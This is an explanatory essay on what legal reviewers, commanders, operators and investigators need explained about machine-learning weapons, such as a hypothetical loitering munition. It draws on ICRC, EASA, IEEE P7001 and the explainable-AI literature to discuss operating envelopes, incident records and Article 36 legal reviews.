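# What operators, commanders, legal reviewers and investigators each need explained about a weapon

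## The weapon, the four roles and the law they apply

A machine-learning weapon is a weapon in which a model trained on data performs a targeting function, such as recognising vehicles, that engineers would otherwise have to write out as rules. The model may sit in a missile, a guided bomb or a loitering munition, which is a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Critics often call such weapons unexplainable, and diplomats have taken up the complaint. In 2026 a group of government experts at the United Nations drafted requirements for autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft included predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict.)

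At least four people need the weapon explained to them. A lawyer decides whether the armed forces may have it, and a commander decides where and for how long to use it. An operator has perhaps a few seconds to judge a single attack. An investigator examines what happened when something has gone wrong.

In an invented example, a loitering munition with a camera searches a set area for self-propelled artillery, meaning heavy guns that move on their own tracks or wheels. Civilian trucks use the roads in the same area. The munition detects 95% of the artillery pieces that come into view and falsely reports 1% of the civilian trucks as artillery. An operator at a ground station sees the camera's picture and can call off an attack while the radio link holds. The figures don't describe a real weapon and shouldn't be taken as typical of one.

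The 1% is the munition's false-alarm rate, the share of non-targets (here, trucks) that it wrongly reports as targets. It is easy to misread as the share of the munition's reports that turn out to be trucks. That share also depends on how many trucks are on the road that day, which cannot be learned from testing the munition.

### How a recognition model works

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. A grey image of 200 by 200 pixels is 40,000 numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. The recognition model is a long calculation that turns those numbers into a score for each thing it can report: artillery piece, truck or empty ground.

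In a common design the calculation runs in layers. For the first layer the computer takes a small patch of the picture, say three pixels by three. It multiplies each of the nine brightness values by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products and one further constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative:

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉ + b)

Here the x's are the brightness values, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The computer repeats this at every position in the picture, with many different sets of nine weights. One set might give a large result at vertical edges between light and dark, and another at corners. Each layer after the first does similar arithmetic on the results of the layer before it, and after enough layers each number depends on a large part of the picture.

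The last layer yields one raw number per class. A standard formula turns these into shares that add up to one by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and dividing each result by the total. If the raw numbers are 4.0 for artillery, 1.5 for truck and 0.5 for empty ground, the shares are about 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The arithmetic does not guarantee that nine out of ten pictures with a 0.90 share for artillery really show artillery, even though the share looks like a probability.

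The munition reports artillery when the first share passes a threshold that people have set in advance. This picture produces a report at a threshold of 0.85 but not at 0.95. With a lower threshold, the munition reports more guns as artillery, but also more trucks. The 95% and the 1% therefore both describe the munition at one threshold, and changing that threshold changes both.

A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. Developers collect thousands of pictures, and people label each one. The weights start as random numbers. The program runs the pictures through the model and measures how far the scores are from the labels. For each weight, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this until the model gets most of the pictures right. The developers then freeze the weights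 and load them into the weapon.

Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that without this freezing, a weapon could almost certainly not undergo the testing that lawful fielding requires, since it would keep learning in the field and might no longer match the version tested.

The model is opaque because its file doesn't include any explanation of what the numbers mean. A model of this kind can contain millions of weights, and an engineer with access to the file can print every one of them and log every multiplication. But the training program only corrected errors, and nothing in that process reserved one weight for gun barrels and another for tracks. Whatever separates guns from trucks ends up spread over a great many numbers, most of which also help recognise other things. If the munition reports a truck as artillery, the complete record of why is a list of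 millions of correct sums that ends in 0.90. Researchers have methods for extracting partial accounts from such a record, but they have to reconstruct a readable reason because none was ever written down.

In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes two Israeli weapons that show the contrast with older designs. The Harpy, a loitering munition, detects radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match. It breaks off if the radar stops emitting. An engineer with the right records could in principle explain a Harpy's attack by pointing to an entry in the library. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, has a recognition mode that learns the characteristics of target types before the strike and matches its camera images against them, so the engineer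 would have no comparable entry to point to.

Sari adds that learned recognition works through "proxy features standing in for the legally relevant ones". A lawyer wants to know whether an object is military, but the model's score reflects how closely the object resembles pictures labelled "artillery". The resemblance may lie in the barrel, the camouflage netting, or the churned mud that often surrounds guns in photographs. If the test pictures come from the same places as the training pictures, a model that relies on mud can perform as well on the test as one that relies on barrels.

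The ICRC (2026) has warned that building AI into autonomous weapons, especially non-deterministic AI, makes them far less predictable. A frozen recognition model is nearly deterministic, because it gives the same picture the same score every time, or very nearly. The warning still applies to it, because nobody can say with confidence what score it will give a picture unlike anything in its training set, such as a flatbed truck with a long pipe on it.

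### Weapons that select targets and software that proposes them

The same trained model could also run on a computer at a headquarters, marking suspected gun positions on drone footage for an analyst to check. It would then be part of a decision-support system, which proposes or ranks targets for people to approve and does not itself use force. Sari argues in a Lieber Institute post that such a system differs from an autonomous weapon in who selects the target.

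The US Department of Defense uses a similar definition, which Lundgren and Wood take as the standard one. It covers a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so the munition in the example is still covered despite its ground station. A bill in the US Congress calls weapons "semi-autonomous" if they are meant to engage only targets that a person has already selected, even if the machine finds and tracks potential targets and points them out to the operator.

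The standard definition of an autonomous weapon does not require machine learning. Lundgren and Wood point out that it covers landmines and missile-interception systems that have existed for decades, and that an autonomous weapon may be purely mechanical or full of AI, transparent or opaque. They think the definition is too broad for most purposes, but it does show that autonomy and opacity are separate properties. A landmine is autonomous and easy to explain, while a decision-support system that attacks nothing itself may rank targets for reasons nobody can determine.

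On 4 September 2026 the UN expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed by consensus on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), also by Sari, quotes it in full. The core of the characterisation describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

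The munition apparently counts as autonomous even though a person told it to look for artillery. In an unofficial United Nations transcript, the group's chair explains that a system still counts if people set only a category of targets and the system itself determines which objects within it to engage. The case is different if the attackers have picked out a particular formation themselves. Here, people set only the category, self-propelled artillery, and the munition chooses targets within it.

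Software that is not itself a weapon is still subject to legal scrutiny. In *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (2015), which concerns the duty to review new weapons, Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute concluded that a surveillance system needs a legal review if it gathers and processes information for targeting. The 2026 wording may cover more software. Sari's EJIL: Talk! post observes that "operating together" is a loose phrase, and that almost any node in a network of sensors and analysis programs might count as a component of the weapon it feeds.

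### The rules

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, binds states and people. Machines have no duties under it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft of the expert group's report, recorded provisional agreement on this point. Four rules matter most here.

Distinction means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. It also prohibits any weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective.

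Proportionality forbids an attack if the attackers should expect the incidental civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

Feasible precautions are the practicable steps that attackers must take to verify their targets and to limit harm to civilians.

The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Some states, including Turkey, have not joined the Protocol. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the ICRC says the duty arguably binds them anyway, since no state may use illegal weapons and a state can hardly avoid using them without checking its weapons first.

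These are old rules for weapons in general, and for now they are the only rules available. In November 2026 the convention's review conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, as the ICRC (2026) reported with regret.

The guns in the example are a fairly easy case under the first rule. Self-propelled artillery is military by nature, like a tank or a warship. The ICRC contrasts such objects with a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon that strikes the bus an hour late strikes a civilian object, but a gun's status does not change in this way. The trucks are the harder case. Autonomous weapons already in use attack missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A munition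 over a road with traffic is operating outside those conditions.

### The four roles in order of time

The legal reviewer comes first, before the armed forces field the weapon and possibly years before anyone fires it. The reviewer considers the weapon's design and its normal or expected use, not a particular battle. Rules such as proportionality depend on circumstances, so under the ICRC's guide it is mostly commanders who apply them, case by case. But the guide also says that reviewers should attach conditions to an approval where the weapon needs them, to be included in the rules of engagement or operating procedures. For instance, a reviewer might approve the munition only for areas with little civilian traffic.

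The commander takes over before a mission and knows things the reviewer could not, such as whether harvest trucks are filling the roads this week. The commander can refuse to use the munition or set limits on it. The GGE on LAWS listed the main limits in its earlier draft: the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon may carry out on its own.

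During the mission, the operator deals with one picture at a time and needs a working radio link to have any useful role. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous system may act where communications are cut, and faster than a commander can intervene. If jamming breaks the link, the only human control left is what the commander set before launch.

Lawyers disagree about how much verification people must finish before launch. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari's Lieber Institute post divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the object in law, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that was classified. Before launch, people can determine that self-propelled guns are lawful targets,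 but they cannot confirm that a particular shape under the trees is such a gun, because nobody has found it yet. On Sari's account, the munition performs that last task, and the duty to verify continues after launch.

The ICRC's position paper, as Sari reports it, treats the attack as beginning at activation. On this view, the user must be satisfied at that point that every strike the munition might make will be lawful, which is realistic only with tight limits on area, time and target type. Sari replies that the same paper calls on attackers to keep gathering information during an attack, and that when a weapon picks its own targets, only the machine is there to do so. That reply is hard to answer when the munition is out of radio contact. The disagreement matters less for what people need to know, because on either view someone has to know before launch how often the munition mistakes a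 truck for a gun in the kind of terrain where it will be used.

The investigator starts work after a truck has been hit, when the munition that hit it no longer exists. The GGE on LAWS draft spelled out the armed forces' duty to look into possible violations, so the investigator may belong to them, but may also come from a court, a parliament or a newspaper. Sari would let people delegate a verification task to a machine only if the operator can anticipate how the machine will perform it and can account afterwards for how it did. A 1% false-alarm rate helps the operator anticipate the machine's performance, but to account for it afterwards, the investigator has to find out what happened with that particular truck.

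## Three kinds of knowledge about a weapon

A weapon's false-alarm rate, an account of what happened to one truck, and an explanation of how the model works are three different kinds of knowledge. Someone who complains that a weapon is unexplainable may be missing any of them.

A model-level explanation describes how the trained model turned inputs into an output. The operating envelope is the set of conditions in which tests show that the weapon's error rates stay below a given limit. The incident record contains the inputs, outputs, software version, settings and human actions that an investigator can use to reconstruct an engagement.

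### Explaining the model

A model-level explanation may concern one output, such as the artillery score of 0.90 that a particular truck received, or the model in general, such as what it tends to respond to in pictures of guns.

To explain one output, engineers often make a saliency map, a copy of the picture in which colour marks the areas that most affected the score. One way is to cover each small patch of the picture in turn, run the model again and note how far the score falls. If covering the mud around the truck cuts the score for artillery from 0.90 to 0.30, and covering the truck hardly changes it, the score depended mostly on the mud. To explain the model in general, engineers can search for pictures that make one part of it respond as strongly as possible and see what those pictures have in common. The European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, lists both methods in Issue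 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), but only as examples, because research is still developing.

Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, warn that many techniques for producing such maps are unstable or unreliable. They also worry that when a map highlights something plausible, viewers tend to take it as confirming what they already believed, unless they also see cases where a change in the picture changes the answer. For example, the map might highlight a long pipe on a flatbed truck, and an operator expecting guns would take it for a gun barrel.

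### Stating the envelope

Let c stand for one combination of conditions, such as dry farmland in summer daylight with trucks on the roads. The envelope is then

{ c : P(error | c) < L }

or, in words, every c for which the probability of an error, given c, is below a limit L that people have chosen. Missed guns and false alarms each need their own limit, and c belongs in the envelope only if the munition meets both.

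Nobody can observe that probability directly. Testers count errors in a sample, and a lucky sample can make a poor weapon look good. So in practice they replace the probability with U(c), an upper bound that they calculate from the tests at a stated confidence:

{ c : U(c) < L }

At 95% confidence, the method of calculation gives a bound below the true error rate in no more than 5% of test series.

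Suppose the limit for false alarms is 2%. In summer daylight the testers show the munition 1,000 trucks, and it reports ten of them as artillery. The observed rate is 1% and the upper bound is about 1.7%, so summer daylight is inside the envelope. In snow they show it only 100 trucks, and it reports one as artillery. The observed rate is again 1%, but the upper bound is about 4.7%, so snow is outside the envelope. The munition may be just as good in snow, but the testers haven't shown it. Even with no false alarms, they would need 149 trucks to get the bound below 2%.

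This arithmetic works only if the test trucks are a fair sample of the trucks on the real roads, which a thousand pictures of the same four trucks would not be. The rate is also an average over everything that c includes. If one truck in 200 carries a long pipe, and the munition mistakes every such pipe for a gun, these errors add only half a percentage point to the false-alarm rate, so the munition could still stay within its limit.

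Testers can deal with this by treating pipe trucks as a separate condition, but finer divisions require more tests. Five types of terrain, four of light and four of weather already make 80 combinations. Even with no errors, testing 149 trucks in each combination would take nearly 12,000 trucks.

In war, the enemy adapts to a weapon in ways a test range can't fully reproduce. Preece and Cerutti (2019), in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, list a shortage of real training data and opponents who use deception to defeat algorithms as features of military operations. Once gun crews learn what kind of weapon is being used against them, they may disguise their guns as trucks. The weapon's error rate then changes even though the terrain, light and weather stay the same.

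Aviation has a similar concept to the envelope, the operational design domain, which sets out the conditions for which engineers design and train a machine-learning component. EASA wants the system to check during use that its inputs still fall inside this domain, in their distribution as well as their range. At dusk, each picture from the munition's camera might be within the tested range of brightness, but a whole mission of pictures from the dark end of that range would have a different distribution from the test pictures.

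### Keeping the record

For the munition, a useful record would include the last pictures before impact, the score for each, the threshold, the software version and the limits the commander set. It would also show whether the radio link was up and what the operator saw and did. EASA asks for much the same from aircraft systems, whose records should let investigators reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and find when communication between the system and its user got worse. The agency also wants airborne systems to have a memory that survives a crash. The explosion destroys a munition's memory, so the ground station has to receive the data beforehand.

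A person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the other two. An engineer at the manufacturer may know from many saliency maps that the model relies on barrels and tracks, yet have no test results from snow and no recording of the strike. A test officer can measure how often the munition mistakes trucks for guns in summer without knowing why it does so or anything about the truck it hit on Tuesday. An investigator may have a complete recording of Tuesday's strike, including the score of 0.90, the threshold of 0.85 and the operator who watched and did nothing. The recording alone doesn't show whether the munition makes this mistake with one truck in a hundred or one in five, or what in the picture raised the score.

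The three kinds of knowledge do support each other. With the recorded picture and the same software version, an engineer can run the model again and make a saliency map of the fatal output. If the map highlights mud, testers have a reason to try the system on dry ground. EASA puts the tests first and considers explanation impractical until engineers have reason to be confident in the system's performance.

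### Sorting explanations by recipient

Researchers had begun to sort explanations by recipient well before the diplomats put explainability into their draft. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without saying who is doing the interpreting. They distinguish six roles:

- Creators build or own the system.
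- Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs.
- Executors make decisions that the outputs inform.
- Decision-subjects are the people whom those decisions affect.
- Data-subjects are people whose personal data went into training.
- Examiners test, audit or investigate the system.

The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence funded this work. One of its scenarios is an order to kill or capture someone whom a machine-learning system has helped to recognise. In this scenario, the operators are military analysts, the executor is the mission commander and the examiners are the jurors of a later tribunal. The decision-subject is "the target, or agent identified as the target", which also covers people whom the system has misidentified.

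Tomsett and colleagues distinguish explanations of a system's outputs from transparency about its internals and training data. In their view, executors need explanations but rarely need transparency unless they also operate the system, while examiners need both. An examiner investigating a past decision also needs the system to respond as it would have at the time. This is difficult if the model keeps learning, but much easier if it is frozen and somebody has kept the exact version.

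The commander in this scenario decides about a target that the software has already helped to find, which fits a decision-support system. The commander of the loitering munition decides before launch, when the model has produced no output to explain and the commander can know only the envelope. While the radio link holds, the operator at the ground station is both operator and executor. When the link fails, nobody is the executor, although Tomsett and colleagues write that every such system has one.

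Their examiner also combines two of the four military roles, the legal reviewer and the investigator, though they note that people who test a system before use look at possible future outputs while investigators look at past ones. For a weapon it seems better to split the roles, because the legal reviewer has no incident to reconstruct and the investigator can't get far without a record of one.

Several of the same researchers then asked what an explanation for all these people should contain. Preece and colleagues divide the interested parties into developers, theorists, ethicists and users, counting lawyers, journalists and policy-makers among the ethicists. They propose a single explanation for all four groups, with three layers that recipients can open as needed.

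They call the bottom layer traceability, meaning a link to the model's internal states. (Elsewhere the word has a wider meaning, the ability to trace a system's behaviour back to its data, design choices, software version and the people responsible.) If the model reports artillery, this layer might be a saliency map. The justification layer explains the map by labelling its coloured areas, for example as "barrel" or "track". The assurance layer is meant to give people confidence that the system does the right thing more generally. It might contain pictures of similar-looking trucks that the model did not report as guns.

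Preece and Cerutti apply the layers to a surveillance case. Cameras in a marketplace pick up what looks like an outbreak of violence, but sound recordings then reveal rhythmic chanting, because the event is a local dance. The bottom layer would show which movements looked violent, the middle layer would support the conclusion that the scene was harmless, and the top layer would show that the system had evaluated both possibilities.

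Neither paper tests the layers on users, so the layers remain a design proposal. They mostly organise model-level explanation, and none covers what the operator did. A few pictures of trucks that the model identified correctly may reassure an operator, but they don't establish an error rate.

### What practitioners ask for

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Some of the participants were former military. The interviews averaged 23 minutes and followed seven prepared questions, including what participants felt they needed to know about a system to exercise their responsibilities properly.

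The researchers expected all 18 interviewees to want explanations, and better ones than they were getting, but only about half did. Several said they didn't care how the system worked, although 11 of the 18 described situations in which they or others would need the technical detail. Interviewees asked about data more often than about the system's inner workings. They wanted to know what data the system had been trained on and whether it matched the situation in front of them. They also wanted to see edge cases, learn how the system fails and misleads, and try it out. One interviewee described handing a result to a commander with the words "I do not really know how this answer came out".

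Much of what the interviewees wanted was the operating envelope, though they didn't use the term. If someone asks whether the training data matches today's situation, a table of tested conditions is a much better answer than a saliency map. However, the sample was small, the researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts, and the questions were about AI systems in general rather than weapons. The proportions therefore shouldn't be read as a survey of commanders.

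The study produced a "Stakeholder Playbook", which lists for each role what people want explained, what to be careful about and whom they need to be able to reach. Interviewees often raised the last item because they learned most from talking to the engineers. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that developers should deliver every system with a way for users to send them questions. A commander planning next week's mission could use that, but an operator with only a few seconds would have to get the engineers' knowledge in training.

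All but two of the interviewees had worked in more than one role, which complicates any scheme that gives each role its own explanation. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues more generally that role-based schemes are too coarse and too static, and that they confuse what people need with how much they know. An auditor may want detail about a single case without being an expert in machine learning. A journalist investigating a strike may also lack that expertise, yet need the saliency map as much as the manufacturer's engineer does.

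### Standards with levels

The frameworks so far don't specify how much explanation a developer must provide. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE that tries to do so. The draft covers five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system gets a level from 0 to 5 for each group, and an assessor checks whether it has the feature that a level requires. The published version, IEEE 7001-2021, also has five levels for each group, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

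For accident investigators, each level in the draft builds on the one below. Level 1 requires a device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident. Level 2 requires a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions. At level 3, the log follows an industry standard and includes high-level decisions. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for viewing the log.

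An investigator has a fairly full incident record by level 3, and explanations of the model itself begin only at level 4. Even at that level, the munition might log "artillery 0.90, threshold 0.85" as its reason, which is true but doesn't explain why the truck scored 0.90.

For users, level 1 is a manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances, and level 2 is an interactive simulation. At level 3 the robot can answer "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can answer "what would you do if…?". A commander could learn the envelope from a good manual, but would probably prefer level 4. An operator can ask the level 3 question only after the robot has acted, which is too late if the robot is a munition that has exploded. Winfield and colleagues wrote in 2021 that levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics.

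Certifiers receive at least a technical specification and documents showing how the developer checked the system. At higher levels, they may also get the source code and details of where the training data came from. A legal reviewer might ask for similar material, but to find out whether the product's use would be lawful rather than whether it is safe and fit for its purpose.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a munition with a decent manual and no recorder would pass. Winfield and colleagues themselves say that simply calling a system compliant would be misleading. They want people to report the level for each group and to decide which levels a system needs by assessing its ethical risks.

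Aviation guidance from EASA divides recipients by when they need the explanation. "Operational explainability" is for pilots, air traffic controllers and other users during operations. Their explanations have to be clear, relevant to the task and on time, and the designer has to weigh detail against the effort of taking it in. "Development and post-ops explainability" is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who in EASA's view all want a very detailed look at the system's inner workings. EASA groups reviewers with investigators, as Tomsett and colleagues do.

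In its guidance, EASA also sees no need for user explanations when a system is fully autonomous and has no user during operation. The munition is in that position once jamming cuts the link. EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems whose user is remote or absent. Comments are due by August 2026.

These papers are guidance. The agency did not open consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI until November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

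### Where the fit fails

The nearest counterparts of the four military roles are as follows.

| Military role | Tomsett and colleagues | Preece and colleagues | Winfield and colleagues | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reviewer | Examiner | Ethicist | Safety certifier | Certification authority |
| Commander | Executor | User | User | No clear counterpart |
| Operator | Operator, and executor while the link holds | User | User | User in operation |
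| Investigator | Examiner | Ethicist | Accident investigator, or lawyer | Safety investigator |

The commander fits the civilian schemes worst. A pilot or a hospital cleaner uses a machine while it runs, but a commander sets limits for a weapon and then releases it, and the schemes have little to offer someone in that role. The closest civilian equivalent is perhaps an airline manager who decides which routes an aircraft may fly, and EASA's four groups (people who develop, approve, operate or analyse a system) do not include a separate one for that manager.

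The investigator is a close but imperfect match. EASA considers only official safety investigations, which aim to prevent future accidents and do not establish the responsibility of individuals. An inquiry into a strike on a civilian truck may have to establish individual responsibility. Investigators then need to know what the operator could see and had time to do, which a log good enough for repairing the software may leave out.

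EASA will not initially accept machine learning in the most safety-critical functions, because there is no accepted way yet to show that it meets the requirements for them. A weapon's decision about whether a vehicle is a gun or a truck before diving into it would presumably count as such a function, but no aviation regulator has authority over that decision.

The largest gap is access. EASA addresses its requirements to "the applicant", a company that needs the agency's approval, so the agency can insist on seeing the training data. A weapon's legal reviewer works for the state that wants the weapon, and a reporter or a foreign court has no applicant to pressure. Tomsett and colleagues write that a system's owners ultimately decide how transparent to make it, and for whom. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that transparency conflicts with security, where a lack of transparency is "often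 a first line of defence".

The people a weapon strikes have the least access to knowledge about it. Under the draft IEEE standard, the public should at a minimum be able to recognise an autonomous system as one, but an army is unlikely to want that for a munition searching for guns. In Tomsett and colleagues' terms, the gun crew and the truck driver are both decision-subjects. An army has good reason to keep the crew from learning how its munition recognises artillery, but the same secrecy prevents the driver's family from finding out why it hit the truck.

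## What a legal reviewer must be able to determine

Under Article 36, the legal reviewer must decide whether international law would prohibit the use of the weapon in some or all circumstances. If the law would prohibit its use in all circumstances, the state may not use it. If the law would prohibit its use only in some, the reviewer can approve the weapon with conditions or ask the developer to change the design first.

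The reviewer judges the weapon by its normal or expected use. In its 2006 guide, the ICRC explains that a state need not foresee every misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon. Expected use depends on both the manufacturer's description and the doctrine, tactics and operating procedures under which the armed forces plan to use the weapon. If an army buys the loitering munition for open farmland but its planners also intend to attack guns in suburbs with it, the reviewer has to consider both settings.

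### The questions in order

The reviewer starts with bans on particular weapons, such as poison, chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers and fragments that X-rays cannot detect. For these, the reviewer mostly needs to know what the warhead contains and what sets it off, and the trained model hardly matters. But if the developer adds a mode in which the munition lands beside a road and waits for a vehicle, it may count as a mine, and the reviewer has to check the treaty rules on mines. A rocket that releases several of these munitions might count as a cluster munition. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each is designed to detect and engage a single target object. A developer might therefore have to cite the recognition model to show that the weapon is not banned.

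The reviewer must next apply the rule against weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering. This means predicting how large the wounds will be, how many victims will die and what lasting disability the survivors will have, and weighing these harms against the weapon's military purpose. The munition carries an ordinary explosive charge, and the way it recognises artillery does not affect the wounds.

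Recognition can matter even here if the reviewer attaches a condition. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) suggests that a reviewer should allow autonomous incendiary weapons only against structures or vehicles where no people are present. The reviewer would then need to know whether the weapon can tell an empty vehicle from an occupied one, which a model that has learned only to separate guns from trucks can't do.

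The model matters most for the third question, whether the armed forces can direct the weapon at a specific military objective. In its 2026 position paper, the ICRC says the answer depends on whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, whether the sensor picks up the necessary information, whether the software and fuse respond to it correctly, and whether the strike lands where the weapon aimed it. Self-propelled artillery easily fits the legal definition, but it is harder for the reviewer to foresee how often the munition will confuse guns and trucks on the roads where the army expects to use it.

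The share of the munition's reports that are mistaken depends partly on traffic. Suppose it detects 95% of guns and mistakes 1% of trucks for guns. If four guns and ten trucks come into view during a typical search of a quiet road, it makes on average 3.8 correct reports and 0.1 false ones, so fewer than 3% of its reports are trucks. If four guns and 200 trucks come into view on a busy road, it makes two false reports on average, and about a third of its reports are trucks. Additional Protocol I does not specify how many mistakes make a weapon indiscriminate. A reviewer could reasonably approve the munition for the quiet road and refuse it for the busy one.

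Finally, the reviewer asks whether the armed forces can limit the weapon's effects. The forces must foresee the blast radius, the area the munition can reach, how long it stays in the air and what it does if it finds no gun. Under the ICRC's guide, the reviewer also considers whether a weapon still endangers civilians once it has served its military purpose. Most of the answers depend on ordinary components, such as the fuse, the battery and the self-destruct mechanism. The ICRC wants a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism, with a backup, in any autonomous weapon that its user cannot deactivate in time.

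Proportionality and precautions remain largely the commander's responsibility, but the reviewer has to notice if a weapon makes them harder to apply. Buchan imagines testing an unmanned vehicle armed with a machine gun. It distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn those results into a checklist for commanders, in effect writing part of the weapon's operating envelope into the approval.

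If no existing rule covers a weapon, the ICRC's guide also has the reviewer consider the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience", a formula known as the Martens clause. Some lawyers treat the clause as a separate test that every new weapon must pass. A reviewer who agreed might reject a weapon that selects human targets on its own, however accurate it was. Buchan, who treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules, finds that state practice doesn't support these lawyers' view.

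### Whether an opaque weapon can pass

The ICRC's position paper contains an argument that some machine-learning weapons must fail the review. If opacity prevents people from understanding, predicting or explaining a weapon's output, they cannot direct it at a specific military objective, and using it is "tantamount to blind firing". Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A reviewer may approve a weapon only if they can foresee its effects in normal or expected use.
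2. They can foresee those effects only if somebody understands the mechanism that produces them.
3. Nobody understands the mechanism of an opaque model.
4. So a reviewer may not approve a weapon that relies on an opaque model to select targets.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja write in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that a review requires a full understanding of the capability, including the ability to foresee its effects. "Foresee" can't mean predicting every outcome, because no artillery shell would meet that standard. The third premise is broadly true of the munition, although engineers can extract partial accounts from its model.

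The second premise is the doubtful one, because reviewers have long relied on performance data for conventional weapons. Testers fire a few hundred shells, measure how widely they scatter and count the ones that fail to explode. Nobody can explain why a particular shell landed 40 metres to the left, and reviewers don't ask for an explanation. The ICRC's guide treats the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, including failure rates, as particularly relevant to whether a weapon is indiscriminate. It also calls for a full technical description, but its detailed questions about mechanisms are mainly for weapons that injure people in a new way, and those questions concern the wound.

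A weapon can be well understood and still be unlawful. Anti-personnel mines work in a simple way, but most states have banned them because their effects are indiscriminate.

Buchan defends the second premise by arguing that even if tests show that a weapon distinguishes well between combatants and civilians, its compliance "may be more luck than judgement" without a technical explanation. The testers may have seen few errors by chance, which a larger sample would correct. Or the model may have passed by relying on the mud around the guns, which more tests of the same sort won't reveal.

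The second kind of luck is a smaller problem with shells because people understand ballistics. Engineers know that wind, air temperature and barrel wear affect where a shell lands, so they know what to vary in the tests and can calculate what will happen in conditions between the tested ones. Nobody has a complete list of what affects the munition's score. Understanding does matter in conventional reviews, but mostly when somebody decides what to test, before the reviewer sees any figures.

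A more defensible second premise would be that a reviewer can foresee a weapon's effects if somebody understands the mechanism, or if the tests fairly sample the expected conditions of use. The conclusion then no longer follows. An opaque weapon can pass, but only for the conditions that the testers have covered, and the reviewer has less reason to trust it in other conditions than they would with a shell. Buchan reaches a similar conclusion, despite the remark about luck. The technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may restrict it to defensive use, to stable and predictable surroundings or to direct human control. The reviewer refuses the weapon only if such limits are impossible or inadequate.

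The ICRC's position paper is unclear about whether a weapon must be explainable. Its executive summary proposes a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict "or" explain, but the same list in the body of the paper ends in "and", so a weapon may need all three qualities or only one. If it must be explainable, the munition probably fails, since nobody can say why a truck scored 0.90. But the ICRC also says the requirement is meant to let the reviewer anticipate how the weapon will operate, and good test results serve that purpose.

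The organisation finds it difficult to accept that a commander could anticipate the effects of a complex swarm of weapons from probability distributions. This objection is more convincing for swarms than for weapons in general, because a swarm's members react to one another and may behave in ways that never came up in testing. If it applied to all weapons, it would also count against artillery, since a table of where shells land is a probability distribution too.

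Deliberate deception is harder to assess through testing, because testers can't try tricks that an enemy hasn't invented yet. Buchan gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport vehicle. This risk gives a reviewer reason to require an operator who can call off the attack, or to rule out use in areas with civilian traffic.

The ICRC also wants the reviewer to check that the armed forces can meet their legal obligations after an attack, so the reviewer has to find out whether the system will record incidents.

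### Learning in the field and software updates

Everything so far assumes that the model's weights do not change in the field. The ICRC is especially worried about machine-learning weapons whose functioning can change after an attack has begun, because they may apply force in ways the user did not foresee.

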